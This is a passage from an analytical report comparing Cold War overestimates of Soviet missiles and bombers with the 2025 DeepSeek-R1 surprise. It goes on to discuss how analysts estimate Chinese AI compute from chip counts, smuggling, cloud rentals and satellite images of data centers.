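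CIA analysts believed Khrushchev's claim that the Soviet Union was mass-producing missiles, and a June 1959 paper by Proctor and Inlow accepted it as fact. In 1960, the agencies admitted in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* that an exhaustive review had failed to establish any production rate. They still believed that production was under way, partly because the successful test flights "lend credibility to Khrushchev's claim".

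The American agencies had another reason to trust Khrushchev. The Soviet news agency had told the truth when it announced the first ICBM test in August 1957. Four months later, the agencies noted in their estimate that Soviet statements of this type had generally rested on actual performance. A record of accurate claims about tests can make a government's false claims about production easier to believe.

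Khrushchev's boasts did not cause the original error, because the forecast of 500 missiles came more than a year before he claimed mass production. They mainly helped keep the estimates high. They also did not clearly serve Soviet interests. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study, lists about a dozen American strategic weapons programs that the government started or accelerated after the Soviet successes of 1957. By 1961, and probably as early as 1959, the United States was ahead in ICBMs.

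### The Air Force, the Army and the election

In an August 1960 intelligence estimate, the Air Force forecast 700 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, the CIA's director 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The 500-launcher gap between the highest and lowest forecasts was more than five times the number the Soviets actually had in mid-1963. The estimate also contained 36 dissenting footnotes.

The Air Force based its argument on Soviet aims. Its intelligence chief held that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" rather than just enough missiles to deter an attack. Air Force officers thought the search for launch sites was overlooking evidence. They also kept their own long list of suspected sites, and the agencies' joint committee on missiles had to ask the Air Force for it, even though an Air Force colonel chaired the committee.

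Bird and Bird point out that the most exaggerated estimates came from the service most likely to benefit from a large Soviet threat. That was the Air Force, which ran the American bombers and land-based ICBMs, so it is fair to suspect self-interest. But the Army and Navy competed with it for the same money and gained from a small threat, so self-interest could also explain their low estimates. A better test is how each service treated the evidence. The Army argued from what the searches had failed to find. In September 1961, the Air Force still claimed that there had been about 50 launchers in the middle of that year, after satellite photographs had persuaded the other agencies that there were 25 at most.

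Politicians also argued over the estimates. In January 1960 Lyndon Johnson, then a Democratic senator, chaired a hostile hearing at which Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, had to defend the lower figures. John Kennedy and other Democratic senators backed the Air Force generals. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his presidential campaign that year and accused the Republican administration of letting the country fall behind.

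Stoertz argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The agencies never published their figures or compared the two countries' forces, but supporters and critics of the administration did so in public. Stoertz's superiors had requested his review for the CIA director's possible use with a new administration, so he had some reason to spread the blame. He also records that the forecast for mid-1961 had hardly changed by election day. A senator who relied on leaked estimates in 1960 was therefore repeating what the agencies believed, although he may have picked the most alarming parts. In 1963, President Kennedy asked his national security adviser for a history of how the mistake had happened.

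### How the photographs settled it

On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 piloted by Francis Gary Powers. He was due to photograph suspected ICBM sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, both of which turned out to be real. Eisenhower's government then ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, and in October Proctor reported that he could not foresee a breakthrough.

In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights put together. The images were less sharp but covered far more ground. A second mission in December photographed an ICBM site for the first time.

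Other sources weakened the assumption that the SS-6 would be the main Soviet missile. On 24 October 1960 a new type of ICBM exploded at Tyuratam and killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces. Moscow Radio said he had died in an air crash. CIA analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into the area and a three-month halt in launches, and new test flights in February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviets were developing a second missile. In April, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge program when almost nothing existed.

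Even with Penkovsky's reports, the agencies could not say in their June 1961 estimate whether they had found so little because the search was poor or because there was little to find. Satellite photographs taken in June and July then showed two ICBM complexes under construction or in use. The sites closely resembled installations at the test range, so analysts now knew what to look for, and they found nothing in many of the places they had suspected. In September the agencies estimated 10 to 25 launchers.

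Bird and Bird write that only complete coverage of potential sites would have proved that the Soviets had not deployed many missiles. The agencies made their estimate without it. They judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and set the top of their range at 25 to allow for sites they had missed. They had less success persuading the Air Force to accept the estimate.

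The same photographs supported the agencies' estimate of 250 to 300 Soviet medium-range missile launchers, most of them within range of Western Europe. The Soviets had built a large missile force, but it could not reach the United States.

### The bomber gap and the low forecasts of the 1960s

American agencies had made a similar mistake a few years earlier. At an air display in 1955, the Soviets apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers around the reviewing stand in different formations, and observers counted about 20. Allowing for aircraft under repair, analysts assumed a total of up to 40. They expected a rapid buildup and overstated Soviet production of heavy bombers until the end of 1957, but the Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, better analysis and the first U-2 photographs had brought the forecasts close to reality by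 1958.

Correcting the "bomber gap" did not make analysts more cautious about missiles. Stoertz lists the cutback in Soviet bombers among the influences on the ICBM estimates, because analysts presumed that the Soviets had given up bombers to build missiles.

After 1961 the error changed direction. Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, argued in the magazine *Foreign Policy* in 1974 that forecasts in the 1960s had been too low. He compared what secretaries of defense had told Congress to expect with the missiles and bombers the Soviets later deployed. The actual numbers were usually above the middle of the forecast range and often above the top. He was attacking the popular belief that American exaggeration drove the arms race.

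His critics replied that the result depended on what he counted. He had started after the missile gap and left out Soviet missile defenses, which Americans overestimated and built new weapons to overcome. That is a good objection to any claim that the agencies always guessed low, but their forecasts of missile numbers were still too low. *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, a CIA history, also found them too low, and attributes the error to estimators' failure to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force.

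The size of the Soviet buildup supports this explanation. An American estimate released through The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, gives 1,527 operational Soviet ICBM launchers in October 1972. The Soviets had 91 in mid-1963, so they added an average of about 155 a year. In September 1961 the agencies had written that the Soviets could manage 100, or possibly even 150, a year from about 1963. Their estimate of how fast the Soviets could build was close, but they did not expect Soviet leaders to keep up that pace for nine years.

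## Was DeepSeek-R1 a strategic surprise, and for whom?

In both Cold War cases the Soviet government hid its weapons programs, and Khrushchev also boasted of missiles he did not have. DeepSeek, a private AI company in Hangzhou, China, published its work online. On 20 January 2025 it released a model called R1, whose parameters anyone could download for free. A week later American technology shares fell sharply, and people in Washington and Silicon Valley were comparing the release to Sputnik. Those who were surprised had held quite different beliefs beforehand, and much of the evidence against those beliefs was already public.

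### From a hedge fund's side project to R1

Liang Wenfeng, who ran High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to decide its trades, started DeepSeek in 2023. According to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, it began as a side project. Liang's goal was artificial general intelligence, a machine that can learn and do tasks as a human does. Most Chinese companies were content to adapt existing open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, but Liang wanted his staff to design new kinds of model suited to a country with limited access to advanced chips. He thought China was short of confidence and organization rather than money. He hired recent graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities and left them largely free to choose their tasks.

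DeepSeek released V2 in mid-2024, and by Liang's account it set off a price war with much larger Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent. V3 followed in December 2024, with a technical report on how DeepSeek had built it. Mok puts V3 level with GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of the time.

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3, which answers questions straight away, to work through problems at length first. OpenAI had introduced this type of model, called a reasoning model, with o1, which it previewed in September 2024. DeepSeek relied on reinforcement learning, in which developers set a model problems and reward successful attempts, so that the model becomes more likely to use whatever worked. Sebastian Elbaum, a technologist quoted in Froman's *DeepSeek* (2025), highlights that DeepSeek did this without human intervention. A team that already had a good ordinary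 model could therefore make a reasoning model fairly quickly, which helps to explain why OpenAI's lead was so short.

Mok reports that R1 matched the quality of o1 on standard tests. It was also nearly twice as fast and 90 percent cheaper to use, although o1 Pro, a stronger version of OpenAI's model, still gave better answers. DeepSeek claimed that R1 beat o1 on several tests. However, the security firm Enkrypt AI found R1 four times as likely as o1 to write malware and other insecure code. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* reports that three other Chinese laboratories announced models before the Lunar New Year holiday that they claimed could match o1.

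DeepSeek also offered a free chatbot app, which reached the top of Apple's list of free apps in the United States and 51 other countries. On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers use, fell by 17 or 18 percent, cutting the company's market value by about 590 billion dollars. The shares rose about 9 percent on Tuesday, recovering roughly two-fifths of the loss.

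According to Froman, investors sold because they feared that if a Chinese newcomer could rival the American giants with mostly less advanced chips, Nvidia and the rest of the American AI industry might be worth much less than they had thought. The number behind this fear was DeepSeek's claim to have spent under six million dollars on the final training run of V3. DeepSeek had published that figure in the V3 technical report in December, about a month before the market fell, so the date of the fall mainly shows when investors started paying attention.

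### What anyone could have read

The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* lists signs American intelligence might have followed. As early as 2023, Chinese media ran glowing profiles of DeepSeek that described its pursuit of artificial general intelligence and its "massive" new office of 1,950 square meters. Hangzhou had the country's largest computing voucher program, which repaid model developers up to 250 million yuan (about 34 million dollars) a year for buying compute. SemiAnalysis, an American chip research firm, had published several pieces on DeepSeek's capabilities.

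These signs vary a lot in value. Plenty of Chinese start-ups must have had flattering press and large offices in 2023, so flagging them all would have produced a long list of little use. The Cipher Brief concedes that it is writing with hindsight and that critics might call this a search for a needle in a haystack. It answers that analysts could have started from China's AI policies, which would have led them to Hangzhou, but they would still have had to search a city of millions of people.

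The evidence got much better during 2024. In July, in a long interview with 36Kr, a Chinese technology news site, Liang said that Chinese AI would not follow others forever. *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025) quotes him as saying that his company's problem had never been funding but the embargo on high-end chips. Fist took the quotation from ChinaTalk, an American newsletter that published its own article on the company, *DeepSeek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*, on 27 November 2024. DeepSeek had released a public preview of R1 a week before that article, and it released V3 in December.

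Anyone following DeepSeek had about two months' direct warning of R1. They could have made an output-based estimate by testing DeepSeek's preview model, without knowing anything about the company's offices or funding. Two months is still a short time for a government to reach a judgment and act on it, and these two fell between a US presidential election and an inauguration.

The Cipher Brief cites reports that Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the autumn of 2024, and reasonably infers that at least some people in national security knew of it. But this does not show that any analyst had told the secretary of defense what it meant. Similarly, in 1949 the Air Force had radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test while the CIA's estimators were reissuing their forecast of a Soviet bomb in 1953.

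After R1 made DeepSeek famous, Hoover Institution researchers traced the careers of the people named on its papers, using affiliation data going back to 1989. An intelligence agency could have done the same in 2024 if it had thought DeepSeek worth the effort.

### Who was surprised

The Cipher Brief reports that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. R1 came out the day Biden's officials left office, so if they were surprised, either nobody had clearly warned them about DeepSeek while they were in charge or they had ignored a warning. Trump's officials had a political reason to call it a shock. India Today's *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for US AI, White House says* reports that his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told reporters the previous administration had "sat on their hands" while China built its AI program. She added that the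 National Security Council was reviewing the security risks. Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry and also "very much a positive development", since cheaper AI would save money.

Members of Congress mostly didn't know what to believe. In Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025), published two days after the market fall, Senator Mark Warner, then vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asks whether DeepSeek is as powerful as it claims. Senator John Cornyn passes on a suggestion that China might be lying. Unlike Khrushchev's missile claims, DeepSeek's claims about R1's abilities were easy to check, because anyone with enough computers could download the model and test it. Fist complains that Washington's first reaction rested entirely on DeepSeek's own account of its model. The government had no team of experts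 ready to examine it.

Some months later Warner was blunter, telling a reporter that the American intelligence agencies had been "caught off guard", according to The Economist's *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (2025). His committee oversees the agencies and he has access to classified reports, so his remark is the best public evidence on the point. But the quotation is only three words long and gives no details of what the agencies had looked for or missed.

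What US intelligence agencies knew about DeepSeek remains classified, so outsiders have had to guess. Chip Usher, who directs intelligence work at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told The Cipher Brief that the agencies had probably not seen that DeepSeek was close to a breakthrough. He acknowledged that he was inferring this from the reactions of the market and policymakers, which is weak evidence because policymakers can be surprised when their analysts were not. Historians can explain the 1949 error in detail only because the government released its estimates, and nobody outside government can yet do the same for DeepSeek.

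The same Economist article, in a fuller reprint in Mint (2025), reports that in 2024 the Biden administration feared that Chinese spies and soldiers might adopt AI faster than American ones. The administration ordered its agencies to experiment more boldly and work more closely with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Officials seem to have worried about how fast China would use AI, perhaps because they took the American lead in the models themselves for granted.

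Accounts conflict on whether R1 surprised AI researchers. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that it shocked the policy community but not most people in AI research. Their evidence about researchers is a discussion among Stanford faculty, published about three weeks after the release, which is thin support for "most". Froman writes that DeepSeek stunned many researchers, but he also includes a colleague's account of a dinner with machine-learning scientists on the day of the market fall, where the mood was excited. Academics there hoped that cheaper methods would let them test ideas they had been unable to afford. The Washington Times (2025) reports that R1 jarred OpenAI, its American competitors, and the government.

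Both accounts could be true. Someone who had read DeepSeek's papers would have expected the company to produce a strong new model. The American laboratories had a narrower and more consequential expectation about who would reproduce o1.

### What OpenAI had told officials

Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's relations with the armed forces and intelligence agencies, described this expectation at a conference in Washington in June 2025. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, her team told senior American officials, including some from the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, that OpenAI believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. Five months later, she said, DeepSeek arrived. OpenAI had not expected a Chinese laboratory to be the first to reproduce its breakthrough.

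OpenAI correctly forecast how long it would take another laboratory to catch up, but was wrong about which one would do it. R1 was released a little over four months after the preview of o1 in September 2024, and the forecast holds whether one counts from that preview or from the earlier briefing. American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb, getting the country right but the date wrong.

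The briefing was also accurate, but it described a six-month lead over "the competition," meaning the closest competitor, and made no specific claim about China. An official who assumed that the closest competitor was another American company would have concluded that China was more than six months behind, even if OpenAI's team did not say so. If the officials had asked for a separate estimate of the best Chinese laboratory, somebody would have had to look at DeepSeek.

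The officials also got their estimate from OpenAI, which had no special insight into its Chinese rivals. OpenAI knew better than anyone how hard it had been to build o1, but it could only guess how hard it would be for a rival that now knew the approach worked, just as Soviet physicists knew after July 1945 that an atomic bomb could work.

Mulligan's story calls for some caution because she told it months afterward, her job is to bring OpenAI and the government closer together, and it makes the company look like a good forecaster. No record of the briefing is public. One forecast that comes true within a two-month range is also weak evidence of how well OpenAI would do next time. But she was admitting that her company had misjudged its rivals, which people seldom make up.

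### Was it a Sputnik moment?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and ally of Trump, called R1 a "Sputnik moment" for AI. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, used the same phrase. It spread, and witnesses at a House hearing on 8 April 2025 were still arguing over it.

Langan Riekhof and Lin count R1 as a strategic surprise because it overturned officials' assumption that China could not produce advanced, globally competitive AI at scale. They call this a failure of imagination. Programmers had known for decades how to tailor software to the specific chip it runs on, but the practice fell out of favor as chips got cheaper and faster. Chinese engineers revived it when export controls cut them off from the best chips. Outside observers had mirror-imaged the technology, assuming that progress always came from better hardware. Langan Riekhof and Lin also blame a lack of regular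 contact between officials and the researchers who better understood Chinese progress.

Fist, who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a research organization, told the House hearing that the Sputnik analogy was technically misleading. Sputnik was a dramatic leap, whereas DeepSeek's best work was comparable to American models from mid-2024, about eight months behind. The Soviets also built Sputnik with their own technology and kept it closed, while DeepSeek gave its models away, trained them on Nvidia chips and used an architecture that Google researchers had invented.

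Fist explains in a footnote that the figure of eight months compares V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, counting from the date when Anthropic reportedly finished training its model. The interval between o1 and R1 was four or five months, so for the type of model that had caused the alarm, DeepSeek was closer than he suggested. He is still right that DeepSeek was behind, whereas the Soviets in October 1957 were ahead.

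Others at the hearing were just as divided. Thierer (2025) opened *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* under the heading "China Has Caught Up" and said he was as stunned as the members of Congress. Representative Haley Stevens, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, accepted that R1 was on a par with some of the most advanced American systems but questioned the Sputnik label (Stevens 2025).

Fist disagrees with Langan Riekhof and Lin less than it seems, because he is talking about capability and they are talking about what policymakers expected. He agrees that policymakers were surprised, and told Congress that DeepSeek's impact "caught Washington off guard". He and Usher both compare it with a surprise less than a year and a half earlier, in 2023, when the Chinese company Huawei released a smartphone containing a more advanced Chinese-made chip than Washington had thought possible.

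R1 meets most of the criteria for a strategic surprise. A rival produced it, policymakers did not expect it, and it upset an assumption behind their plans. R1 may not meet the remaining criterion, a major response. Sputnik went up in October 1957, and by February 1958 the American government had created the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA. After R1, the White House ordered a review, the Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek, and Congress argued about export controls. Mok thought the political response "rather subdued". The White House had announced its largest AI measure of that month, the $500 billion Stargate plan for data centers, before the market fell. The administration published an AI Action Plan in July 2025, but The Washington Times judged that many in American industry had become complacent again after the initial alarm. In their account of the case, Langan Riekhof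 and Lin name no response on the scale of 1958.

R1 was a strategic surprise in the sense that it changed what American officials believed about China, but it is much harder to show that it changed what they did.

### Hidden or overlooked?

DeepSeek did keep some things to itself, and these matter more for some of the upset beliefs than for others.

| Belief that R1 upset | Public evidence against it before 20 January 2025 | What DeepSeek had not disclosed |
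|---|---|---|
| China could not build models close to the best American ones | V2 and V3, Liang's interview, American coverage of the company | Very little |
| An American laboratory would be the first to match o1 | The preview of R1 in November 2024 | How it had trained R1, and any use of American models' outputs |
| The best models need enormous spending | The V3 technical report, from December 2024 | Its total spending and its full stock of chips |

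Concealment explains hardly any of the surprise that a Chinese company could build a model like R1. DeepSeek published its models because it wanted people to use them. Before the release, it had only the usual commercial reasons to keep R1 secret, and it had already shown a preview. Mok thinks it unlikely that the state planned DeepSeek's rise. CSIS suspects that the Chinese government orchestrated the cluster of releases in January, but laboratories hurrying to publish before a national holiday would produce the same pattern. If Beijing did arrange the releases, its aim was publicity.

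Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, may explain some of DeepSeek's speed. Developers also use it legitimately on their own models. In the public advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek of running organized campaigns since at least 2024 to train V3 and R1 on the outputs of American models. The agencies add that the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and that Chinese companies sent their requests through intermediaries that disguised who was asking. If the agencies are right, DeepSeek hid one of its methods, and an analyst who didn't know about that method would have expected DeepSeek to take longer.

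American companies may have been better placed than intelligence agencies to notice DeepSeek's progress. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American* (2026) reports that, shortly after DeepSeek's app became a hit, OpenAI said it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation and had investigated several companies, including DeepSeek. Engadget doesn't say when they first became suspicious. If it was before R1's release in January 2025, the best secret evidence about R1 was in American companies' records.

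DeepSeek's spending and chip holdings were the most thoroughly hidden facts about it, and they are still disputed. They contributed to the alarm on Wall Street but had little to do with the surprise in Washington, because an official who had tested the R1 preview in November would have known what the model could do without knowing what it cost.

Inattention therefore better explains most of the surprise, though it took several forms. Some people had the evidence and did not pass it on, others never asked, and some believed that Chinese companies only copy. Ewbank says many in the national security community still held that belief when R1 appeared. Mike Kuiken, a member of the commission that advises Congress on China, told The Washington Times that nobody should be surprised when engineers under export controls find other routes. Choudhury, Balasubramanian and Xu (2025), in *Why DeepSeek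 shouldn't have been a surprise*, go further and argue that management theory predicts cheap challengers that are good enough for many users. The theory does predict such challengers, but not which company it will be or when, and all of these people commented after R1 appeared.

DeepSeek's next big release, V4 in April 2026, is a better test of whether expectations or capabilities caused the shock. It was the company's first model with a new architecture since R1. DeepSeek's own paper put V4 about three to six months behind the best American models, similar to the gap between o1 and R1. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the reaction was far more muted than the reaction to R1. By then people expected a Chinese company to be a few months behind.

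## How much can be inferred from a rival's chips and spending?

Investors judged DeepSeek by the spending it reported. Analysts who make an input-based estimate of a rival's AI similarly judge it by its chips and money, in four steps.

The analyst starts by counting the chips the rival can use. Chinese companies get theirs from legal imports, smugglers, Chinese factories, and data centers abroad that rent out capacity. The analyst then converts these chips to a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, which is the work one Nvidia H100 chip can do. The next step is to adjust for efficiency, since one developer may get a better model than another from the same compute. Finally, the analyst infers what models the rival could train, which depends on how many chips it can link together for a single training run.

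### What DeepSeek's 5.6 million dollars paid for

DeepSeek estimated the cost of training V3 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. It multiplied the hours the chips ran by an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour per chip.

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
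|---|---|---|
| Learning from 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final tuning to human preferences | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Divided among 2,048 chips, the total comes to about 57 days.

Outsiders can partly check DeepSeek's claim that it trained V3 in 2,664,000 H800 chip-hours. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so training it on the reported 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. To do that in the reported chip-hours, each chip must average about 340 trillion operations a second, about a sixth of an H800's top speed with 8-bit numbers. That rate is believable, so the chip-hours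 are consistent with the published model. The check cannot confirm the number of tokens, which only DeepSeek knows.

DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the $5.6 million covered only the official training run, not earlier research and test runs on the model's design and data. The figure also leaves out staff and treats the chips as rented. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, describes two large batches of H100s that work out to about $25,000 a chip. At that price, 2,048 chips would cost about $51 million, nine times the stated cost of training. DeepSeek also tuned V3 partly on examples from its R1 series, and the 5,000 hours in the table don't include the work of building those models.

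The $5.6 million is therefore an estimate of the cost of repeating the final run for someone who already knew exactly what to do and could rent the chips. Investors who read it as the cost of catching up with OpenAI misread a fairly clear statement.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

Outsiders' estimates of DeepSeek's total stock of chips were far higher than 2,048. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, an American company that sold training data to AI developers, said on television that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which export controls barred from China. SemiAnalysis, which sells research to investors and the chip industry, replied about a week later that DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, but that most were weaker versions made for China. It estimated that they had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. It published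 no documents to support its chip count.

In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to get chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia answered that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither source was neutral, because the official's government was defending its export controls and Nvidia was lobbying against them.

That September, DeepSeek's researchers reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000, using 512 H800s. In supplementary material, they acknowledged that the company also owned A100s, an older chip under export controls, and had used them for preparatory work. That does not prove smuggling, because the hedge fund had bought thousands of A100s before the controls began.

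DeepSeek's figure of 2,048 chips and SemiAnalysis's figure of 50,000 could both be correct, because a company can train its final model on a small part of its stock and use the rest for experiments, customers and, in this case, trading. An analyst forecasting DeepSeek's next model would need to know the whole stock, but nobody outside the company has produced an inventory.

### The Huawei phone of 2023

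Analysts can also misjudge which chips a rival can make. On 29 August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei began selling a new phone, the Mate 60 Pro, during a visit to China by Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, whose department ran the export controls. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made the phone's processor with a 7-nanometer process. The number is an industry label for a generation of chips, with smaller numbers for more advanced generations. Washington had designed its October 2022 controls to keep Chinese factories from going beyond roughly the 14-nanometer generation.

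The evidence had been public for a year. In July 2022 TechInsights reported finding a 7-nanometer SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. SMIC's method was also familiar. The company lacked the newest lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, so it passed each chip through older machines several times. Taiwan's TSMC had made its first 7-nanometer chips with older machines in 2018. As with DeepSeek, many of those surprised had not been following specialists.

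Raimondo told Congress in September 2023 that the government had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale". The distinction was reasonable, because a working phone shows that a factory can make the chip, but not how many it makes or how many it throws away. American analysts had the same difficulty with Soviet missiles.

### Chips made in China

Huawei also designs Ascend, the leading Chinese AI chips. The market research firm IDC counted 572,000 AI chips shipped by Huawei in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. IDC counted 678,000 from Nvidia, down 44 percent, and about two million from all makers. It did not specify whether the Nvidia figure includes smuggled chips.

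Huawei's account is rosier. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's head, said Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in Chinese sales, although he conceded that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. He may have meant a different period from IDC's. Huawei benefits from looking like the market leader, so Xu's admission that its factories cannot meet demand even within China is more credible than his sales claim. Epoch AI blames a shortage of the high-speed memory these chips need.

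Sales figures for Chinese chips can also overstate what Chinese factories can do. In 2024 TechInsights found silicon made by TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend chip, so part of an apparently domestic product came from abroad.

Satellites can photograph the buildings that house a rival's chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates how much heat the rooftop cooling equipment at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia could remove, and from that how much power the machines inside could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense AI servers, with an estimated 286 megawatts between them. In one image the cooling fans had colored "ghosts", a sign that they were turning, and three of the four buildings appeared to be running.

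To estimate the number of chips from power, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the mix of chips it was selling about four months earlier. That gave 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Using Huawei's disclosures, they rated a 910C at 0.76 of an H100 and got a total of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, DeepSeek researchers rated the 910C at only 60 percent of an H100. With that rating, the 910Cs at Horinger would equal about 63,000 H100s instead of 80,000. DeepSeek had to run its own software on the chip, so its rating is probably a better guide to how the chip performs in practice.

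The photographs don't show what is inside the racks. That uncertainty is modest for one building but matters more when an analyst extends the method to a whole country. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger, one of the largest AI data centers in China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even the top of their range would not change that comparison much.

Announced plans are a worse guide to a rival's AI capacity than finished data centers. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) reports a count of more than 250 Chinese AI data centers by a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government, but the count includes sites that had only been announced. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, reports a draft plan for a national data center network that would run on 80 percent Chinese chips by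 2028, but doubts that factories can make enough of them. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American fears rest partly on mistaking ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities.

Permission to sell chips to a rival can also be a misleading guide to how many it receives. At the end of 2025 the American government announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, but Beijing requires Chinese companies to seek approval before importing such chips, according to The Standard. ServerNews reports that Nvidia said in its second-quarter results it had begun shipping small batches, worth less than 1 percent of its data center revenue.

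### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. Its 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggling would have supplied more than half of that compute.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first started from cases in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Its analysts lowered this figure because some allegations may be false, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. They guessed that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, partly because tax authorities catch about a quarter of tax evasion. The second method multiplied the number of gray-market sellers in China in 2024, between 38 and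 150, by the number of chips each sold in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the 282,000. In one, prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment specified only $510 million worth as having reached China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could account for about 86,000. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

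Other published estimates agree fairly well with Epoch AI's, but the estimates are not independent. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald made one for 2024 at the Center for a New American Security. ChinaTalk began its own estimate from theirs, and Epoch AI borrowed their method for counting sellers, so a mistake in that method would affect all three.

In November 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to Thomas in *SemiAnalysis Suspects US Intelligence Role in Jensen Huang's Exit*. That is about a million H100s if each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. The estimate is higher than Epoch AI's, but it covers most of another year of smuggling, so the two could be consistent. SemiAnalysis also claimed that the Commerce Department agreed with it, but offered no evidence.

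Rented chips never enter China, so customs records and satellite photographs of Chinese sites don't help count them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a possible range of 670,000 to nine million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because cloud companies do not publish who their customers are.

Later work has narrowed the range. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group that supports tighter controls, estimated that China rented the equivalent of one million H100s out of a total of 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had put the rented share at more than a third in April, and its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cut this to about a fifth in November. Some of the change reflects a new model of Chinese compute, so it doesn't show that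 Chinese companies were renting less. In April ChinaTalk had stressed how variable its total was and hoped that the American government had a better one in secret.

Chinese companies' rented chips are also concentrated in a few places. About 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a license to supply chips to any foreign data center that rents a Chinese company more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. ChinaTalk, which welcomed the rule, reports an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories bear the "fingerprint" of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese companies can get Blackwells only by renting or smuggling them. If the analysis holds up, researchers can learn something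 about a laboratory's undisclosed chips from its published models.

### Spending

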